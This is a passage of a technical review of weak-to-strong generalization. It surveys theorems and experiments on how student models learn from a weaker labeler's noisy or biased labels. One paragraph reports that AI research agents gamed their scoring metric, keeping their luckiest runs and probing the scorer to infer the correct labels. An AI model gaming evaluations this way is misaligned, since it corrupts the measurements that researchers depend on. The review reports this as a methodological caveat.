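A larger student didn't help in this case. Six student models with 8 to 89 million parameters, trained on BiomedCLIP's labels, had AUCs between 0.841 and 0.865. A student trained only on 100 expert labels reached 0.868.

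The result was reversed for chest X-rays, where each image has 15 separate yes-or-no labels. Students scored about 0.62 with BiomedCLIP's labels and 0.58 to 0.60 with random flips. Most of the conditions are rare. If 2 percent of patients have a condition, flipping 28.3 percent of the labels at random produces so many false positives that only about one positive label in 20 is right. BiomedCLIP judged only whether an X-ray looked abnormal, and the researchers applied that answer to all 15 labels, but it was still a useful clue to most of the conditions.

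This is consistent with the theory of random noise, which guarantees recovery only with enough data, and these students had 5,000 weakly labeled images. The error rates were also matched less closely than for the tissue samples, because one coarse answer stood in for 15 finer ones.

In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) compared two kinds of artificial label errors in a task much like the company's. Their student model reads a message and picks from a list of options, such as the department that should handle it. After training on 2,818 examples with unaltered labels, it was right 86.9 percent of the time. They then replaced 20 percent of the labels, either with a random wrong option or with the wrong option that earlier models most often confused with the right one.

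Random replacements lowered the student's accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, and confusable ones lowered it by 7.4. With random replacements, the student was about 83.5 percent accurate, although only 80 percent of its labels were correct. With confusable replacements, it was about as accurate as its labels. When 40 percent of the labels were random errors, the student was still right about 78 percent of the time.

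Both kinds of error are random in that chance decides which examples get a wrong label. Every option keeps its correct label about 80 percent of the time, so more data should reduce the damage in both cases. The larger loss seems to occur because errors that all favor the same wrong option are harder to outweigh with correct labels. The evidence is thin, however, because each condition had only one training run. Khan and Misri also chose the confusable options by looking at the test questions, which may have exaggerated the difference.

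### What the answer key measures

All these experiments depend on an answer key, and how impressive a result looks depends partly on the baseline. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from a labeler's internal activations whether each of its labels was right, then kept only the labels the network rated most likely to be right. In one experiment on science and general-knowledge questions, the labeler was right 43.1 percent of the time. The student reached 74.7 percent with unfiltered labels, 80.9 percent with filtered ones and 81.2 percent with correct ones.

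The unfiltered labels gave a PGR of 0.83 by Burns and colleagues' formula. The student was already right 73.8 percent of the time before any training, which is a PGR of 0.81, so it had almost all of its lead over the labeler before learning anything from it. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure progress from the untrained student's accuracy, and by that measure the unfiltered labels recovered only 12 percent of the possible improvement.

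The filter narrows the gap by removing wrong labels, so it changes both the error rate and the pattern of errors. It also needs correct labels from a related source. For these questions, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained the filter on a different benchmark with known answers.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better methods, using PGR as the score. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days.

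One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates the labeler's error rate on each example, much like η(x) under Massart noise. The labels alone are not enough to estimate this rate, so the method uses the strong model's initial predictions as a rough guide to the truth. When Wen and colleagues tried the method on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they did not elicit the model's initial predictions well enough.

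The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some exploited this by keeping the luckiest of many training runs, or by changing one answer at a time and working out the correct label from the change in the score. Burns and colleagues had also checked their methods against correct labels many times during development, though they held back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks until the end.

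If nobody could grade the work, there would be no correct labels to train the ceiling model or measure the labeler's accuracy, so PGR could not be computed.

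## When a fixed labeler's errors look random to the student: theorems from 1998 to 2026

A trained model normally gives the same answer each time it reads the same message, so its chance of mislabeling that message is either 0 or 1. Random classification noise and Massart noise both require that chance to be below 1/2, so neither fits such a labeler on the messages it gets wrong. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) raises this objection to theories that treat a weaker model's labels as randomly corrupted copies of the correct ones. Agnostic noise fits, but then we can guarantee only that a student will match its labeler.

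A fixed labeler's errors can still look random to a student. The student computes a list of features from each message, called a representation, and has to give the same answer to all messages with the same features. Suppose the labeler fails whenever a customer misspells the product's name, and the student's features record what happened to the customer but not the spelling. The mislabeled messages are then scattered among correctly labeled ones that look identical to the student.

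Write φ(x) for the features of message x. The rate that matters to the student is the labeler's error rate among messages with the same features:

η(z) = Pr[w(x) ≠ f(x) | φ(x) = z].

If the features determine the correct label, and η(z) never exceeds some bound below 1/2, then the student's data follow the Massart model exactly. The labeler is fixed, but chance decides which of the messages with features z arrives next, so the labeler's errors look random to the student. With enough data, ERM can then bring the student's true error close to zero.

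Suppose the features sort the mail into a few groups, and all messages in a group have the same correct label. With plenty of data, ERM gives each group the label the labeler uses most often there. The student therefore gets a whole group right if the labeler is right about more than half of it, and gets the whole group wrong if the labeler is wrong about more than half. The table compares two companies.

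| Group | Share of the mail | Labeler's error rate in the group | Labeler's errors, as a share of all mail | Student's errors, as a share of all mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A: lost parcels | 60% | 10% | 6% | 0% |
| Company A: order questions | 30% | 40% | 12% | 0% |
| Company A: sarcastic praise | 10% | 60% | 6% | 10% |
| **Company A: total** | 100% | | **24%** | **10%** |
| Company B: lost parcels | 60% | 5% | 3% | 0% |
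| Company B: sarcastic praise | 40% | 60% | 24% | 40% |
| **Company B: total** | 100% | | **27%** | **40%** |

The two labelers are about equally accurate, but the student at company A makes less than half as many errors as its labeler, while the student at company B makes about one and a half times as many. The student can't tell from the labels that the praise is sarcastic. The labeler calls 40 percent of it a complaint, but it could have produced the same labels if the praise were sincere and the labeler were wrong about 40 percent of it.

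More detailed features would help at company B and hurt at company A. If the features also separated the messages the labeler gets right from those it gets wrong, the student would copy the labeler and have 27 percent error at B and 24 percent at A. A student does best with features that determine the correct label but leave out whatever triggers the labeler's mistakes. In Burns and colleagues' experiment with linear probes, the students had all of their labelers' features and hardly improved on the labelers.

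### Labelers and students with independent information

Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, gave conditions under which a fixed labeler's mistakes act as random noise. Their example was a program that sorts web pages. Each page has two views, the words on the page itself and the words in the links that point to it. Either view alone is enough to classify the page correctly. The labeler uses only one view, x₁, and the student uses only the other, x₂.

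The main assumption is that the views are independent once we know the correct label. For example, if we know that a page is the home page of a university course, knowing the words in the links doesn't help us predict the words on the page. The labeler's mistakes depend only on x₁, so for a given correct label, their rate is the same whatever x₂ is. We call this rate α for positive examples and β for negative ones.

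To find the two rates, let p be the share of examples that are positive, c the share that the labeler calls positive, and q the share of those that really are positive. Correctly labeled positives make up qc of all examples, and negatives that the labeler calls positive make up (1 − q)c. Therefore

α = 1 − qc/p and β = (1 − q)c/(1 − p),

and adding them gives

α + β = 1 − c(q − p)/(p(1 − p)).

The sum is below 1 exactly when q is greater than p, that is, when the examples the labeler calls positive are positive more often than examples in general. Blum and Mitchell proved that this condition is enough, as long as the sum isn't extremely close to 1.

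For example, suppose the labeler reads only the subject lines of the company's mail, and the student reads only the bodies. Complaints make up 30 percent of the mail. The labeler misses 60 percent of them and wrongly flags 10 percent of the other messages, so α = 0.6, β = 0.1, and its true error is 25 percent. Since α is above 1/2, this isn't Massart noise. ERM can fail here because the target differs from 25 percent of the labels, while the rule "nothing is a complaint" differs from only 19 percent, the share of messages the labeler flags.

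The student can fix this by adding noise, changing a random third of the "not a complaint" labels to "complaint". The share of wrong labels falls from 60 to 40 percent among real complaints and rises from 10 to 40 percent among the other messages, so the labels now have random classification noise at a single rate. For the company's conjunctions, 26,300 messages are then enough to get the student's true error down to 5 percent, with 99 percent confidence.

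In general, when α is larger than β, the student changes each negative label with probability (α − β)/(1 + α − β). This makes both error rates equal to

α/(1 + α − β),

which is below 1/2 exactly when α + β is below 1. When β is larger, the student changes positive labels instead.

A student that doesn't know α and β can try every possible number of changes and test the resulting hypotheses on fresh labels. Blum and Mitchell score each hypothesis by adding the share of messages labeled "not a complaint" that it calls complaints to the share of messages labeled "complaint" that it doesn't. A lower score always means a lower sum of the true error rates on complaints and on other messages. Counting disagreements would again favor "nothing is a complaint", but in the example that hypothesis scores 1 and the target scores 0.59.

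So if a student can learn a class efficiently under random noise, it can also learn it here from unlabeled examples and one barely useful labeler. The worst case for adversarial labels doesn't apply because few targets remain plausible. If the student knows the distribution of the unlabeled examples, it can narrow the targets to the four rules that always give the same answer from both views: the correct rule, its opposite, "everything is positive" and "nothing is positive". The labels then only have to be good enough to identify the correct rule.

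Blum and Mitchell took this as a sign that their assumption might be unrealistic. They had thought independence somewhat plausible because a page and the links to it are written by different people. In an extended version of the paper, they allowed the two views to point to different answers, as long as the views are independent given those answers. If the views disagree on 10 percent of the company's mail, half in each direction, the margin 1 − α − β falls from 0.3 to about 0.23 but stays positive, so the student can still learn.

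They also tested a practical version on 1,051 web pages, 22 percent of them course home pages, from four computer science departments. They trained one classifier on each view (page text and link text), using the same 12 correctly labeled pages. The classifiers then took turns adding the pages they were most confident about to a shared training set. After 30 rounds, the page-text classifier's average error over five runs had fallen from 12.9 to 6.2 percent, and the link-text classifier's from 12.4 to 11.6 percent. Link texts contain few words, which may explain the smaller gain.

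### Mistakes with correctly labeled neighbors

Lang and colleagues replaced independence with a weaker assumption about similar inputs. Take all the inputs with one particular correct label, and suppose the labeler is wrong on a share α of them. Let b be the share of these mistakes that the student corrects. With only two possible labels, the student's error on these inputs is

err(h) = disagreement(h) + α − 2αb.

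If b is zero, this is the upper bound that holds for any adversarial labels. To improve on it, we need a reason to expect the student to correct some mistakes.

According to Lang and colleagues, this happens because the labeler's mistakes have correctly labeled neighbors. Two messages might count as neighbors if one paraphrases the other. Their condition, called expansion, applies to any large enough set of correctly labeled inputs on which the student is right. The set's neighbors must include a share of the labeler's mistakes at least c times the set's share of the correctly labeled inputs. If c = 0.8 and the student is right on 90 percent of the correctly labeled inputs, the neighbors of those inputs include at least 72 percent of the mistakes. The student corrects those mistakes if it gives neighbors the same answer.

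When the student's disagreement is low enough, it must be right on at least three quarters of the correctly labeled inputs, so b is at least 3c/4. This leads to the bound

err(h) ≤ disagreement(h) + α(1 − 3c/2) + ρ · 2α/(1 − 2α),

where ρ is the share of inputs that the student answers differently from some neighbor. Suppose the labeler is wrong on 20 percent of the inputs, the student disagrees with it on 20 percent, c is 0.8 and ρ is zero. The student's error is then at most 16 percent, and a tighter version of the bound gives 10 percent. Lang and colleagues also proved a version for students that give most neighbors, but not all, the same answer.

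The employees who judged complaints by anger score show when expansion holds. Two scores are neighbors here if they are within 0.005 of each other. When the first employee reverses her answer in 100 narrow bands, every score she mislabels has a correctly labeled neighbor. The employee who uses a cutoff of 0.4 instead of 0.5 mislabels every score in between, and only 5 percent of that range has correctly labeled neighbors on the same side of the correct cutoff. Giving neighbors the same label would lead a student to correct the narrow bands, but would not lead it to correct the range between 0.4 and 0.5.

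Lang and colleagues tested the theory on film reviews. The labeler was a simple rule that called a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if it appeared less often, and gave no label otherwise. The student was a linear classifier that used features from a pretrained language model. For the reviews with labels, they measured:

| Reviews | Labeler's error | Expansion c | Student's disagreement | Upper bound on the student's error | Student's error |
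|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 12% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 29% | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the labeler's mistakes on negative reviews but did slightly worse than the labeler on positive ones, as the bounds had suggested. It also learned to classify reviews that contained neither "incredible" nor "horrible", with error rates of 16 percent on negative reviews and 29 percent on positive ones. A student that only counted words could have copied the labeler's rule exactly by ignoring every word except those two.

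This is one small experiment, and the bounds make little or no allowance for paraphrases that the student treats differently. Lang and colleagues estimated c with a heuristic because they knew of no efficient way to find the set with the worst expansion. Measuring expansion also requires correct labels, so a company that has only the labeler's answers can't check the assumption.

They also restate a 2020 theorem about self-training, where a model learns from labels that an earlier model produced. The theorem assumes the labeler is wrong on less than a third of each class, and the neighborhood of any set of mistakes is at least c times as probable as the set, with c above 3. A student that balances agreement with the labels against consistency between neighbors then has an error of at most 2/(c − 1) times the labeler's, plus a term for neighbors whose correct labels differ. With c = 5, the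 first term is half the labeler's error.

Correct labels can also teach a student to use evidence that the labeler can't. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, study inputs with an easy signal, a hard signal or both. The labeler is a linear model that can use only the easy signal, so it does no better than guessing when only the hard one is present. The student, a small nonlinear network, can use both.

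For the company, the easy signal might be the word "refund" and the hard signal sarcasm. Suppose 50 percent of messages contain only the easy signal, 40 percent contain both and 10 percent contain only the hard one. The labeler gets half of the last group wrong, for a true error of 5 percent. But half of all messages contain the hard signal, and only a tenth of those are mislabeled. A student that learns what the hard signal means from the other nine tenths can classify every message correctly. Even if the labeler got every message with only the hard signal wrong, just a fifth of all messages containing that signal would be mislabeled.

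Oh and colleagues proved that ordinary gradient descent can bring the student's error close to zero when data is plentiful and enough inputs contain both signals. In their experiments, the student's error rose back to about the labeler's if they kept training until it fit every label.

### Gains from early stopping and limited data

Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, worked out how much a student can gain from early stopping in a simple network. The first layer consists of fixed random features, and training adjusts only how the second layer combines them. The labeler has few random features and the student has many. Both predict numbers, and their error is measured by squared loss, the average squared distance from the correct value, scaled so that always predicting zero gives a loss of 1.

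Gradient descent learns some patterns in the labels much faster than others. After training for time t, the student has learned a share 1 − e^(−λt) of a pattern, where λ is that pattern's learning speed. At t = 5, it has learned 99.3 percent of a pattern with λ = 1 but only 4.9 percent of one with λ = 0.01. At t = 500, it has learned nearly all of both. If the correct rule consists of fast patterns and most of the labeler's errors are in slow ones, stopping at the right time lets the student learn the rule without most of the errors. If the correct rule also includes slow patterns, the student will miss most of those too.

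Even with the best stopping time, the improvement has a limit. If the labeler's loss is L, the student's loss is at least

¼ · (√(1 + 3L) − √(1 − L))²,

which is never below ¾L². A labeler with a loss of 0.1 can produce a student with a loss of 0.009 at best. For a labeler with a loss of 0.9, the best possible is 0.65.

A slightly weaker limit has a short proof. If we measure the size of a set of predictions by the square root of their average square, the correct values have size 1. The labeler is the best fit that its features allow, so by Pythagoras's theorem its predictions have size √(1 − L). Early stopping can only shrink them, so the student's predictions are no larger. The student's predictions are therefore at least 1 − √(1 − L) away from the correct values, and squaring this distance gives a loss of at least L²/4. This limit also holds for a chain of students, each trained on the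 one before.

Medvedev and colleagues also showed that some linear networks come close to the limit, with a student loss proportional to L² up to logarithmic factors. Under this limit, a labeler that is only slightly better than useless can't produce a good student in this setting. Blum and Mitchell's theorem allows it because their student searches a concept class for a rule that explains the labels, while a student in a random-feature network can only shrink parts of the labeler's predictions. The limit doesn't translate directly into classification errors. If the correct value is 1, a prediction of 0.1 has a large squared loss but the right sign.

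A student can also beat its labeler without stopping early. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies linear regression where the labeler and the student have the same features and training method, and both train until they fit their data exactly. The student has fewer examples than features, so many rules fit its data, and the training method picks the one with the smallest weights. This rule reproduces only part of the labeler's rule. The missing part may contain more of the labeler's errors than of the correct rule, depending on how variation is spread across the features.

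In many cases the student therefore beats the labeler only with an intermediate number of labels, because it learns too little of the correct rule from too few and also learns the labeler's errors from too many. For some noise levels and patterns of variation, there are two separate ranges in which the student beats the labeler, and for others it does so with any number of labels below the number of features. If the student has more random features than the labeler, the smaller of the number of labels and the number of features determines how much of the labeler's error passes to the student.

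Under random classification noise, more labels always help because fresh errors cancel out. When the labeler is fixed and the student can represent its rule, more labels instead eventually lead the student to reproduce that rule, including its errors. Zeinalpour and Najafi point to a similar pattern in a large 2025 study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues, where adding labels from the weaker model eventually removed the student's advantage.

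### Labels with a lasting bias

None of these mechanisms helps with a bias that affects all similar inputs in the same way. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) describes a strong model that has learned several ways of answering but doesn't know which one people want. A weaker model's labels carry some information about that preference, but also the weaker model's bias.

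Suppose the student, a strong model, has seen companies that count feature requests as complaints and companies that don't. The employee's labels show which convention her company follows, but she also consistently rates complaints as less urgent than they are. If the student learns to predict urgency from her ratings, more ratings make its estimates more precise, but they are still too low. Somerstep and colleagues proved that, in their regression setting, training on the weak labels leaves an error that doesn't go to zero however much data the student has. Mixing in the student's original training data doesn't fix this, because that data reflects the wrong mixture of conventions.

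An alternative is label refinement, in which the strong model reads some of the weak labels as examples and then writes its own. This can remove the employee's bias about urgency if the strong model knows how to rate urgency under each convention. But the model still has to infer the convention from her labels. If it infers the wrong one 20 percent of the time, 20 percent of the new labels follow the wrong convention. Somerstep and colleagues showed that refinement also leaves an error, except in special cases. They found a procedure that converges to the correct answers by mathematically correcting for this confusion between conventions, but they describe it as idealized and possibly impractical.

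This doesn't contradict the more optimistic theorems. A student can beat its labeler without converging to the truth, as the student at company A does with its 10 percent error. Those theorems also assume that the labeler's errors differ from the correct rule in some way the student can exploit, which is not true of a bias shared by all similar inputs.

### Slips and shared misconceptions in human labels

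Human labelers make both kinds of error. Hitting the wrong key or skipping a line is a slip, and the same person would probably answer correctly on another day. Slips may be more common on long or confusing messages, but as long as they affect fewer than half of any group of similar messages, they are Massart noise and a student can average them away.

A misconception produces the same wrong answer each time, but its errors can still average out in two ways. If only a few labelers have it, others will usually outvote them on similar messages. If the student's features don't record what triggers the misconception, the wrong labels get mixed in with correct ones. For example, an employee who never takes complaints about one product seriously does little harm if the student's features leave out product names and she judges the other products correctly.

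Misconceptions are most likely to survive when most labelers share them and the student can recognize them. Burns and colleagues warned that pretraining on human writing may help a student do so. The labeler's view and the student's are also less likely to be independent here. If the people who wrote the student's text share a misconception with the labelers, the text itself may predict the wrong labels.

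Comparing labelers reveals slips but not shared misconceptions. Suppose each employee is wrong on 20 percent of the mail, with 15 percent being mistakes they all share and 5 percent being independent slips. Two employees then disagree on only about 9 percent of the mail, as we would expect if each were wrong on just 5 percent. A majority vote of five employees removes nearly all the slips but is still wrong on slightly more than 15 percent of the mail. If all their errors were independent, the same vote would be wrong on about 6 percent.
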